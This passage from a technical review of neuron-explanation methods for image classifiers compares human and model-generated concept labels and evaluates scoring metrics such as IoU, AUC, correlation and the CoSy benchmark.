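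In the main experiment, La Rosa and Gilpin explained 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier. They used the same ADE20K images, concept names and search with the human masks and with CAT-Seg's. They also tried Mask2Former, a segmentation model that recognises only the categories of COCO, another image collection. The table gives the average IoU, along with the share of concepts on which the explanations from human masks and CAT-Seg's masks agreed:

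| Activation range | Human masks | Mask2Former | CAT-Seg | Concepts in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 | 86% |
| Second | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 91% |
| Third | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 | 82% |
| Fourth | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 70% |
| Highest | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 56% |

The article's main table gives CAT-Seg an IoU of 0.130 in the third range, but that whole row repeats the scores for the second range, almost certainly because of a copying mistake. The figure used above, 0.105, comes from the appendix, which reports the same experiment.

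CAT-Seg's lead of 0.009 in the highest range is small, only a fifth of the standard deviation between neurons (0.044). It comes mainly from coverage, since the formulas based on CAT-Seg's masks covered 21% of the active pixels, compared with 18% for human masks. P(active | concept), counted in pixels, was 14% for both. Of the four other open-vocabulary models that La Rosa and Gilpin tried, three also scored slightly higher than human masks in this range (0.075 to 0.082) and one scored lower (0.064).

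They repeated the comparison with 50 neurons on six more sets of human masks. On five of them, CAT-Seg's IoU in the highest range was within 0.005 of that of the human masks. On the sixth, Pascal VOC, human masks scored 0.077 and the five open-vocabulary models only 0.051 to 0.058. Pascal VOC has 20 object classes. A human annotator can leave a wall unlabelled if "wall" is not on the list, but these models generally have to assign a listed class to every pixel, so the wall might be labelled as part of a sofa. Mask2Former, which used COCO's longer list, scored 0.084 on the same images. This suggests that the short list caused the lower scores, not the use of a model.

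### Why the explanations disagree

The explanations often differ even when the IoU scores are similar. In the highest range, which most other methods try to explain, nearly half of the concepts differ. The better agreement in the lowest range means little, because many formulas there are default answers that don't describe anything the neuron selectively responds to.

Some of the differences come from mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin consider such mistakes easy to spot by looking at the images. Differences in how finely the two sources divide concepts are more common and harder to notice. For one neuron, human masks led to "CD player" and model masks to "video player", probably for the same kind of device. In other cases, the neuron responded to a visual pattern that was not on the list of concepts, and each search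 returned a different substitute.

To measure these effects, La Rosa and Gilpin looked up the conflicting concepts in WordNet and replaced them with a shared broader term where they found a useful one, excluding terms as general as "equipment" or "artefact". They then drew new masks and repeated the process until they found no more matches, which reduced the list from 150 concepts to 101. For the remaining conflicts, they counted how often the two concepts appeared together in the images that fit the explanation.

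| Type of disagreement | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|
| A broader WordNet term covers both concepts | 4% |
| They appear together in more than 75% of the images | 8% |
| They appear together in more than 50% of the images | 17% |
| They rarely or never appear together | 19% |

The shares add up to 48%, more than the 44% of concepts that differed, and the article does not explain why. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute the first two rows, or 12% of all concepts, to differences in naming and detail. Even if we count these as agreement, about a third of all concepts still conflict.

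Beam search is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. La Rosa and Gilpin found that it can miss the best formula when concepts overlap, but here each pixel has only one concept. Near-ties may matter more. If the two best formulas have IoUs of 0.071 and 0.070, a slight change in the masks can reverse their order. The experiment didn't measure how often explanations change when a second team of people draws the masks, so we can't say how much of the disagreement is due to the model and how much would occur between any two sets of masks.

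### Adding a missing concept

When neither explanation fits because the list lacks a concept, the user can add it. One neuron's explanation was "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. La Rosa and Gilpin looked at the active regions and saw shops and shop windows, which ADE20K's list did not include. They added these concepts, ran the segmentation model again and repeated the search. The new explanation included the added concepts and had a higher IoU. With human masks, annotators would have had to outline every shop window in the dataset.

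The user changes only the list of concepts, and the search ignores any new concept that doesn't match the neuron. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that this keeps the explanation faithful. But a user who keeps adding concepts after looking at the active regions will eventually find one that matches those images by chance. Checking the match on images the user hasn't seen would reduce this risk.

Adding a concept can also change the masks of old ones, because the model chooses between concepts when it labels pixels. If "cat" and "animal" are on the same list, it has to choose between them for every cat. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore put broad and narrow concepts on separate lists. They warn that the segmentation models are weak on patterns and other abstract concepts, partly because they were trained on phrases such as "a photo of a …", which suit objects better. Adding words to the list is therefore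 least likely to help with abstract concepts, which were often missing.

### What a higher IoU can show

La Rosa and Gilpin report the IoU of each explanation against the masks that the search used to find it. CAT-Seg's score of 0.079 therefore measures how well the neuron's active regions match the places where CAT-Seg marks the concept. If CAT-Seg marks the wrong places, the score can rise or fall.

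Suppose a neuron responds to lamps and is active on 10,000 pixels. The active regions are larger than the lamps because the method enlarges them from a coarse activation map. Careful human masks cover 3,000 pixels, all of them active, so the IoU is 3,000 / 10,000, or 0.30. A model's masks are too large and also include 2,000 active pixels of the wall behind the lamps, so they cover 5,000 pixels and the IoU rises to 0.50. The explanation is "lamp" in both cases, but the less accurate masks give it a higher score.

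Naming errors can have a similar effect. If a neuron responds to tanks and the segmentation model consistently labels them as arcade machines, "arcade machine" will have a high IoU.

The similar scores show that formulas found with model masks match the neuron's active regions about as closely as those found with human masks. This is useful because very poor masks would probably match nothing well. But the scores can't establish which explanation is right when the two searches disagree.

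La Rosa and Gilpin could learn more from the same data by scoring the explanations from CAT-Seg's masks against ADE20K's human masks. These explanations would almost always score lower than the ones from human masks, because the search chose the latter for their high IoU on those masks. A tiny drop would mean that the two explanations are nearly interchangeable, while errors in CAT-Seg's masks would be a likely cause of a large drop.

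Scores that use no masks can have the same weakness. Bouanani and colleagues, for example, correlate a neuron's activations with SigLIP's estimates of whether a concept is present, a test they value for needing no human annotations. A high correlation shows that the neuron agrees with SigLIP, which is good evidence only for concepts that SigLIP recognises reliably.

### A network with no suitable human masks

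La Rosa and Gilpin designed their method for cases where nobody has drawn the right masks. They tested it on a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species, using images from CUB, a collection of bird photographs. They listed the species, colours, shapes, parts and patterns, with entries as specific as "curved bird's bill", and improved the list over several rounds. They added ADE20K's concepts to cover backgrounds such as water.

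The version with human masks used ADE20K's images and labels, so a network trained to tell birds apart received pictures of kitchens and streets. In the highest activation range, the average IoU was 0.052 with ADE20K's masks and 0.077 with CAT-Seg's. Some ADE20K labels had very high scores, such as "pool table" with 0.328. The neuron may respond to pool tables, but that doesn't explain how it helps to identify birds.

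Mask2Former scored only 0.029. COCO has a category for "bird" but none for species or parts of birds, so "bird" was often the whole explanation. On average, these explanations covered 67% of the active pixels, but only 3% of the pixels they covered were active.

La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people with experience of AI-related tasks to rate explanations for the highest activation range. Shown images with the active regions highlighted, they rated how many of an explanation's concepts were aligned, how many were precise and how many were relevant, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). A concept was aligned if it appeared in at least some of the regions, precise if it had the right level of detail, and relevant if it helped to distinguish the network's classes.

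| Network | Masks | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Human | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes | Mask2Former | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes | CAT-Seg | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | Human, borrowed from ADE20K | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds | Mask2Former | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | CAT-Seg | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

For the scene network, the ratings for human masks and CAT-Seg's masks did not differ significantly. This result agrees with the IoU scores but does not depend on a model's masks, so it is better evidence that the two sets of masks are about equally good.

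The large difference in relevance for the bird network, 1.51 compared with 4.30, is much weaker evidence about labels. A concept such as "pool table" can't help distinguish bird species, so it would get a low rating even if it described the neuron perfectly. The rating mostly reflects the choice of ADE20K for a bird network. Human masks of wings and bills might have done as well as CAT-Seg's or better. Of the three ratings, alignment comes closest to measuring accuracy, and the borrowed human masks were only 0.15 points behind CAT-Seg's on it.

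Mask2Former had the highest alignment for the bird network because "bird" fits almost any picture of a bird. La Rosa and Gilpin noticed that participants also often rated "bird" as precise, even when the highlighted regions showed only heads or wings. Single-concept explanations had a further advantage because participants had to choose between none and all.

The study had many raters but few neurons. It used 60 questions for each network, each about a different neuron and a single rating. If La Rosa and Gilpin spread these evenly over three kinds of mask and three ratings, each average in the table comes from about seven neurons. The study also used different neurons for each kind of mask, so some of the differences may arise because some neurons were easier to explain. La Rosa and Gilpin think numerical scores should remain the main way to evaluate these explanations.

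### Two collections of human masks

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that human labels also vary. They ran Network Dissection on the same ResNet-18 scene classifier with two parts of Broden, ADE20K (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), and compared the labels of 123 neurons that passed the usual IoU cut-off of 0.04 with both.

| Neuron | Label from ADE20K | Label from Pascal | IoU of ADE20K label | IoU of Pascal label |
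|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | "plant" | "potted plant" | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 386 | "autobus" | "bus" | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 239 | "pool table" | "horse" | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 257 | "tent" | "bus" | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 446 | "pool table" | "TV monitor" | 0.193 | 0.086 |

The main text reports very different labels for 60 neurons (49%), while the appendix reports 69 (56%). The article does not explain why the counts differ, but the count depends on judgement. For example, the appendix classes "sea" and "boat" as very different, and also "car" and "bus".

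Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether these neurons might be polysemantic, with each dataset revealing a different role. They calculated the IoU of both labels on both datasets. Both labels passed 0.04 on the same dataset for only 7 of the 69 neurons, so they concluded that polysemantic neurons were not the reason the labels differed.

The test can't support this conclusion for all of the neurons. ADE20K uses the names "autobus" and "plane" where Pascal uses "bus" and "airplane". The Pascal label was "bus" or "airplane" for 13 of the 69 neurons, and all 13 had an IoU of 0 for that label on ADE20K. Even neuron 172, which was labelled "car" with ADE20K's masks, scored 0 for "bus". This is probably because ADE20K has no masks under those names, not because the neurons fail to respond to buses and planes there. Other concepts may be too rare in ADE20K. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of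 Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's.

A neuron's label may also change with the dataset because Network Dissection presumably sets its threshold, the top 0.5% of the neuron's activations, separately for each one. If a neuron responds strongly to pool tables and Pascal has hardly any, its top 0.5% on Pascal will consist of weaker responses to something else, perhaps horses. Both labels could then be correct, each for a different range of activations.

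The two datasets show the same kinds of scene differently. Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close-ups of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room. To measure how well each dataset represents what the network had learned, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained its final layer on the probing images to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. By this measure, ADE20K is the better choice for the scene network, though still not a close match. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing a network with images that resemble its training data.

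Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared the directions that represent concepts across a whole layer. They found each direction by training a linear classifier on the activations of all the layer's neurons to separate images with a concept from images without it. They did this for 32 common concepts with each dataset, then measured the cosine similarity between the two directions for each concept. The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The highest value was 0.27, for "ceiling". The text gives the average as 0.078, but a table in the article gives 0.087, which matches the average of the individual values.

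The directions from the two datasets were nearly unrelated, which is surprising because the classifiers worked well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on Pascal. However, a layer with hundreds of neurons can separate the same images in many ways. Using the ADE20K direction to find the concept in Pascal's images would better test whether the directions carry over, but the article does not report this test.

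About half of the explanations changed, as in La Rosa and Gilpin's highest activation range. The two figures measure different things, and Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the images as well as the labels. Still, choosing between two human-labelled datasets can affect an explanation at least as visibly as choosing between human and model masks.

### Chance differences between samples

Some explanations would change even between two random samples of images from the same source. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated limits on this kind of error. For IoU, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the measured score differs from the true one by at most

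√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of inputs that activate the neuron, show the concept or both. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.04 for 1,000 such inputs and 0.14 for 100. The error can therefore be larger when the concept is rare and the neuron is seldom active.

The more concepts a search compares, the more likely it is to pick the wrong one by chance. Yan and colleagues divide δ by the number of concepts so that the limits hold for all of them at once. For 1,000 concepts, the limits rise to 0.07 and 0.23. Typical errors will be smaller than these worst-case limits. But many IoU scores in this section are below 0.1, so even 1,000 inputs may not be enough to guarantee that the top-scoring concept is better than the runner-up.

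Yan and colleagues suggest running a method repeatedly on random resamples of the probing dataset, which gives the user a set of plausible concepts for each neuron instead of a single answer, with a known probability that the set includes the right one. This would reveal near-ties between concepts, but not the kind of change that Ramaswamy and colleagues found, because resampling ADE20K cannot produce the images in Pascal. Resampling also takes the labels as given, so a consistent labelling error would affect every resample.

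### Concepts that are hard to learn

A human label can be correct and still be a poor basis for an explanation. Saying that a network recognises bathrooms by their bathtubs and showers assumes that it can recognise bathtubs and showers. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training a linear classifier for each concept on the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They scored each classifier by normalised average precision, which measures how well it ranks images with the concept above those without it and allows a fair comparison between rare and common concepts.

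| Dataset | Median for the concepts | Median for the classes they explain |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, Places365 scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB concepts, CUB bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

Most concepts were much harder to learn than the classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five main concepts in its explanation ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". Ramaswamy and colleagues examined ten scene classes in detail, and each had at least one concept among its top five that was harder to learn than the class itself. They argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn.

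The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts. Some had barely more than ten labelled examples, and many are small objects in large scenes. The classifiers also used features from a different network, though features from a network trained on Places365 gave similar results. Inconsistent labels would also lower the scores, because no classifier can predict them well. A low score may therefore mean that the network does not represent the concept, or that the labels are too few or too unreliable to show that it does. In either case, the label only weakly supports an explanation.

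People also struggle with long lists of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 crowd workers to mark which concepts appeared in an image and then guess the network's prediction from an explanation based on those concepts.

| Shown to participants | Present concepts that they marked | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
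| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images only | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Explanations with more concepts took participants more time and did not improve their guesses. When participants chose between explanations of different lengths, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. These explanations were for whole classes, but people who label a probing dataset could also have difficulty with many concepts. Crowd workers given a list of 32 concepts missed 43% of those that the dataset's annotators had marked as present, and Broden has more than a thousand concepts.

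## Tests of how explanations are scored

Which of two explanations rates higher can depend on the score used, even when the neuron, images and labels are the same. INVERT, for example, did better than Network Dissection on AUC but worse on IoU. Any conclusion about human labels therefore depends on whether the score distinguishes a correct explanation from one that is slightly too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores themselves.

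### Eighteen scores in one framework

They collected evaluations from 19 studies, added some standard statistics, and wrote the resulting 18 scores as functions s(aₖ, cₜ) of the activation vector and the concept vector. In this form, evaluations that look unrelated differ only in the score, the source of the concept vector, the probing dataset, and whether each entry stands for a whole input, a pixel or a token.

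Suppose that both vectors contain only 0s and 1s. Let A be the number of inputs that activate the neuron, C the number that show the concept, and B the number that do both. Then

P(concept | active) = B / A,

P(active | concept) = B / C,

IoU = B / (A + C − B).

When crowd workers judge whether a neuron's most activating images fit an explanation, they measure P(concept | active). When a researcher collects new images of a concept and counts how many activate the neuron, they measure P(active | concept). Papers differ on which of these they call "recall". Oikarinen and colleagues use the word for P(concept | active), while Dalal and colleagues use it for P(active | concept). F1, another common score, is the harmonic mean of the two probabilities. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it ranks explanations in the same order as IoU.

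Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences with an invented neuron that responds to pets. The probing dataset has six images, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Explanation | P(concept \| active) | P(active \| concept) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
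| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

P(concept | active) gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", because every active image shows an animal. P(active | concept) also gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores, because every dog and every cat activates the neuron. Only IoU ranks "pet" above all the others.

### Deleting and adding labels

To check for the same weaknesses in real networks, Oikarinen and colleagues took the correct concept for a neuron and spoiled its labels in two ways:

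- In the missing-labels test, they deleted each positive label with a probability of one half. The remaining labels resemble those of a concept that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats.
- In the extra-labels test, they added positive labels to random inputs until there were twice as many. The result resembles a concept that is too broad, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds to dogs.

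A useful score should fall in both tests. They counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001, after rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. The neurons came from eight settings, including image classifiers, a network trained to recognise features of birds, and two versions of the language model GPT-2. The table gives the average share of neurons for which the score fell:

| Score | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled | Passes? |
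|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| P(concept \| active) | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| P(active \| concept) | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| AUC, as INVERT uses it | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
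| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

A score passed only if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, and in the same tests on simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is computed by ranking the inputs by how likely they are to show the concept and moving a cut-off down the list. It averages P(active | concept) as P(concept | active) rises. Results for the family of scores that MILAN and CLIP-Dissect use were inconclusive because they depended on the settings.

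A figure near 50% means that the score rose about as often as it fell. This is expected of P(active | concept) when labels are missing. If a random half of the dog pictures lose their labels, a dog neuron still activates on about the same fraction of the labelled ones, so the score changes only by chance.

IoU passes on average, but it did poorly on the output neurons of a scene classifier trained on Places365. Deleting half of the labels lowered IoU for only 57% of these neurons, while it lowered correlation for 99%. The likely cause is a threshold that counts each neuron as active on very few images. If a neuron is active on 10 images, all of them among 100 that show the concept, the IoU is 10/100, or 0.10. Deleting half of the labels leaves about 5/55, or 0.09, but if 6 of the 10 active images happen to keep their labels, the IoU rises to 6/54, or 0.11.

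Real concepts are not random subsets of each other, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on ImageNet with broader and narrower classes from WordNet. Some results changed, including balanced accuracy, which went from 0% to 65% in the extra-labels test, but every score that had failed before still failed. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a score could fall in both tests and still be poor in other ways.

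### Why rare concepts cause the failures

P(concept | active) and P(active | concept) each ignore one kind of mistake however common the concept is. Most of the other failures occur only when the concept is rare. Take 100,000 invented images and a neuron that is active on exactly those that show its concept, so that every score starts at 1:

| Score | Concept in 10,000 images, half the labels deleted | Same concept, labels doubled | Concept in 100 images, half the labels deleted | Same concept, labels doubled |
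|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC, as INVERT uses it | 0.974 | 0.75 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Accuracy is the share of images on which the neuron and the label agree. For the rare concept, they agree on 99,900 images because the neuron is inactive and the concept absent, so fifty missing labels barely change the score. They barely change AUC either, because it compares labelled images with all the unlabelled ones, and the 50 images that should have had a label make up only 0.05% of those. IoU leaves out the images that neither activate the neuron nor show the concept, so rarity doesn't affect it.

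Concepts this rare are normal. Each ImageNet class, for example, appears in 0.1% of the images. Deleting half of the labels lowered AUC in only 21% of cases for the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, but in every case for the bird dataset, where each feature appears in at least 5% of the images.

Rarity also makes AUC less certain. Yan and colleagues show that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the AUC measured on n images differs from the true one by at most

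√(ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n)),

where ρ is the share of images that show the concept. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.03 if half of them show the concept and 0.43 if only ten do. The limit for accuracy is 0.01 in both cases, and accuracy also settled down fastest in their simulations. A stable score can still be nearly useless, though, since the accuracy of a rare concept barely changes even when half of its labels are wrong.

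### What this means for labelled data

An annotator who overlooks half of the images that show a concept changes the labels in the same way as the missing-labels test, so every score that passes the test will also fall for a correct explanation when labels are missing by mistake. Suppose that, in the pets example, the annotator labels all the dogs and all the animals but marks only the first dog as a "pet". The IoU of "pet" falls from 1 to 0.33, below both "dog" (0.67) and "animal" (0.50). P(active | concept) is still 1 for "pet", but it can't detect a narrow explanation, because it is also 1 for "dog" and "cat". The scores that can detect a narrow explanation need complete labels.

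Annotators probably write "dog" far more often than "pet" or "animal", which gives the everyday word an advantage when explanations are ranked. If they overlooked the same share of every concept, the ranking might stay the same. A knowledge base can correct the bias toward "dog" by adding "animal" to every image tagged "dog", but it can't add labels for a dog that nobody tagged.

Tests that use generated images also have missing labels. An image generated from the prompt "dog" is labelled as showing a dog, while the ordinary photographs in the comparison set are labelled as not showing one, even if some do. Evaluators who use generated images therefore tend to choose scores that missing labels hardly affect, such as AUC or the difference in average activation. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this choice sensible for such labels, but warn that these scores favour narrow explanations and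 should not be used alone.

They suggest measuring P(active | concept) on generated images and P(concept | active) on real inputs labelled by crowd workers or a model, then combining the two into F1. Another option is to have a model label every image, including the real ones. They also tried the harmonic mean of INVERT's AUC and the AUC computed with the roles of activations and labels swapped. This harmonic mean passed both tests on simulated neurons and did well on real ones, but it narrowly failed the missing-labels test on the hidden neurons of a ResNet-50, where it decreased for only 89% of them.

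Ratings of a neuron's most activating inputs have the opposite bias. Raters who saw only the dogs and the cat would accept "animal" as readily as "pet". Adding a few random inputs does not solve the problem. In the extra-labels test, Oikarinen and colleagues found that the correlation fell for only 60% of neurons when they calculated it from 25 inputs in the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, compared with 99.9% when they used all the inputs. If a concept appears in 0.1% of inputs, doubling its labels puts false ones on another 0.1%, and a random sample of 25 inputs has only about a 2.5% chance of including any of these. Correcting for the oversampling of highly activating inputs would remove the bias, and might make it affordable to calculate better scores from human ratings.

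### The 80% rule

Dalal and colleagues compared Concept Induction, GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of the images found under it activated the neuron, "regardless of how much or how often it activates for non-target images". This rule sets a threshold only on P(active | concept), so "dog", "cat" and "pet" would all be confirmed for the pets neuron, and only "animal" would fail.

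The rule is weakest for neurons that are active on most images, of which this network has several. For example, neuron 43, with the label "central_reservation", is active on 95.5% of images that show a central reservation, but also on 85.0% of those that don't. Since 85% is above the cut-off, many unrelated labels would pass too. If 100 out of 1,000 images show a central reservation, the neuron is active on about 96 of them and on 765 of the other 900. P(concept | active) is then 96/861, or 11%, hardly better than the 10% expected from picking images at random.

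Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that knowing what activates a neuron is not enough, so they also calculated error margins. Their Mann–Whitney test also compares the two groups of images. It in effect tests whether INVERT's AUC differs from 0.5, so with enough images even a small difference will be significant.

### Neurons with known functions

The label tests show which scores detect a mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether the scores can identify the correct concept for a neuron. They took neurons whose function they knew, paired each with every concept on a list, and scored all the pairs. They then measured how well each score ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 concepts, only one pair in a thousand is correct, so a random ranking has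 an AUPRC of about 0.001.

| Score | Average over ten settings |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| P(active \| concept) | 0.804 |
| AUC, as INVERT uses it | 0.757 |
| Difference in average activation | 0.695 |
| P(concept \| active) | 0.672 |
| Correlation, half the inputs from the top activations | 0.661 |

The five scores that passed the label tests rank highest. Correlation probably ranks first because it uses the activations directly, while IoU and F1 need a threshold to divide them into active and inactive, and no single threshold suits every neuron.

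Cosine similarity ranked second, but it is riskier than that rank suggests because it depends on a neuron's average activation. This average doesn't matter to the network, since the next layer can compensate for it. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in the bird network, the result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04 according to their table (the text gives 0.99 and 0.01), while no other score changed. Correlation is the same calculation except that it subtracts the average first.

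The averages also conceal how much depends on the list of concepts. In three cases, Oikarinen and colleagues ran the test with human class labels and again with pseudo-labels from SigLIP, keeping the neurons, images and concepts the same:

| Score | ImageNet classes, human | ImageNet classes, SigLIP | With broader classes, human | With broader classes, SigLIP | Places365, human | Places365, SigLIP |
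|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.940 | 0.703 | 0.969 | 0.833 |
| AUPRC | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.884 | 0.751 | 0.964 | 0.867 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.999 | 0.948 | 0.876 | 0.699 | 0.964 | 0.792 |
| P(active \| concept) | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.859 | 0.643 | 0.964 | 0.777 |
| P(concept \| active) | 0.999 | 0.864 | 0.083 | 0.576 | 0.964 | 0.762 |

With human labels for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even P(concept | active) is almost perfect. No class on this list contains another, so a score's bias towards broader concepts doesn't show. Oikarinen and colleagues then created 400 output neurons for broader classes, such as all dogs, and added those classes to the list. P(concept | active) fell to 0.083, while correlation fell by only 0.06. Tests on ordinary output neurons, which many developers use to validate their methods, can therefore miss a serious bias.

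This is also a cleaner comparison of human labels and pseudo-labels than most. For every score that passed the label tests, human labels did better in all three cases, and their advantage was largest when the list included broader classes. P(concept | active) is an exception with the broader classes, presumably because SigLIP does not give "dog" and "animal" a high probability in every picture of a terrier, which breaks some of the ties.

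But the test uses the same human labels to define the correct answer. The network learned to reproduce ImageNet's classes, including their arbitrary boundaries, and the artificial neurons stand for groups of those classes. SigLIP loses points for correctly marking a second object that the image's single class label leaves out. Pseudo-labels did better in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, but a SigLIP model was the judge there, so each kind of label has done better in a test that favored it. The gap in this table is probably larger than it would be for hidden neurons, which class labels shape less directly. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that hidden neurons may differ from the ones they tested.

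The labels also affect which score works best. With SigLIP's labels, AUPRC did best in all three cases, ahead of correlation, possibly because it uses only the order of the pseudo-label probabilities, so it doesn't matter if they are generally too high or too low.

### CoSy

Neither human labels nor pseudo-labels are necessary if a generator can draw the concept. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, introduced the benchmark that Zaigrajew and colleagues later used to test LINE. It evaluates an explanation in three steps:

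1. Give the explanation to Stable Diffusion XL in a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]", and generate 50 images.
2. Run these images through the network, along with a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images for the data on which the network was trained.
3. Compare the neuron's activations on the two sets by AUC and by the difference between the averages, divided by the standard deviation on the control set.

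Kopf and colleagues checked the CoSy benchmark on 50 output neurons from each of four ImageNet classifiers. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, and randomly chosen ones 0.44 to 0.49. Generated images activated the neurons slightly more than photographs of the same class. These checks show that CoSy can distinguish a correct explanation from a random one, which is much easier than distinguishing it from a nearly correct one. For the pets neuron, "dog" would score as well as "pets", and it would score higher if the neuron responded more strongly to dogs than to cats.

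They then compared three methods on 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. Each cell gives the AUC followed by the difference in average activation:

| Network | Trained on | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.61, 0.69 | 0.93, 3.85 | 0.93, 3.23 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.44, −0.08 | 0.95, 4.98 | 0.96, 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53, 0.12 | 0.78, 1.29 | 0.89, 1.67 |
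| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59, 0.37 | 0.95, 4.59 | 0.73, 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.82, 2.52 | 0.85, 2.21 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.65, 1.11 | 0.92, 3.73 | 0.94, 3.54 |

In CoSy, INVERT, which searches human labels, has the higher AUC on four networks and ties on another. CLIP-Dissect, which uses pseudo-labels, has the larger difference in activation on five. Kopf and colleagues note that AUC may favour INVERT, because INVERT chooses its explanations by AUC. On the four convolutional networks, the AUCs differ by at most 0.03, which chance could produce with 50 neurons. The AUCs differ widely only on the two vision transformers (ViT-B/16 and DINO), and each method leads on one of them. CoSy therefore does not clearly favour either kind of label. CLIP-Dissect also had some help from human labels, since its word list included the class names.

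MILAN, which was trained on human descriptions, scores close to chance. Its explanations include "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw. A low score can mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is vague, or that the generator failed. Kopf and colleagues argue that an explanation should be clear enough to picture, but a neuron in an early layer may really respond to white areas. All the methods had lower scores in the early layers of ResNet-18. FALCON, a fourth method that matches image crops to captions with CLIP, had an AUC of about 0.5 there. The comparison put FALCON at a disadvantage, because Kopf and colleagues had to switch off the filter that normally limits it to the few neurons it can explain, such as five in one of the layers.

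The generator also limits how well CoSy can test a broad explanation. Kopf and colleagues generated images of "ladybug", "pug" and the progressively broader WordNet terms above them, up to "entity". They found no link between how broad a term was and how similar its images were to one another. Fifty pictures of "animal" may therefore show only a small part of what the word covers, and the explanation's score will depend on which animals the generator produces.

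Rankings from CoSy can change when the score does. On the two Places365 networks that Zaigrajew and colleagues tested, LINE had the highest AUC, followed by CLIP-Dissect. But Describe-and-Dissect had the highest correlation between the neuron's activations on real images and SigLIP's estimates of how well they fit the explanation:

| Method | ResNet-18, AUC | ResNet-18, correlation | ResNet-50, AUC | ResNet-50, correlation |
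|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.93 | 0.051 | 0.94 | 0.036 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 0.029 | 0.89 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.064 | 0.84 | 0.057 |
| INVERT | 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.84 | 0.016 |

Correlation is the better score in the label tests, and it covers both the images an explanation describes and those it leaves out. But it relies on SigLIP's estimates, so if SigLIP recognises one method's phrases better than another's, that method will look more accurate than it is.

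## Human ratings and the cost of annotation

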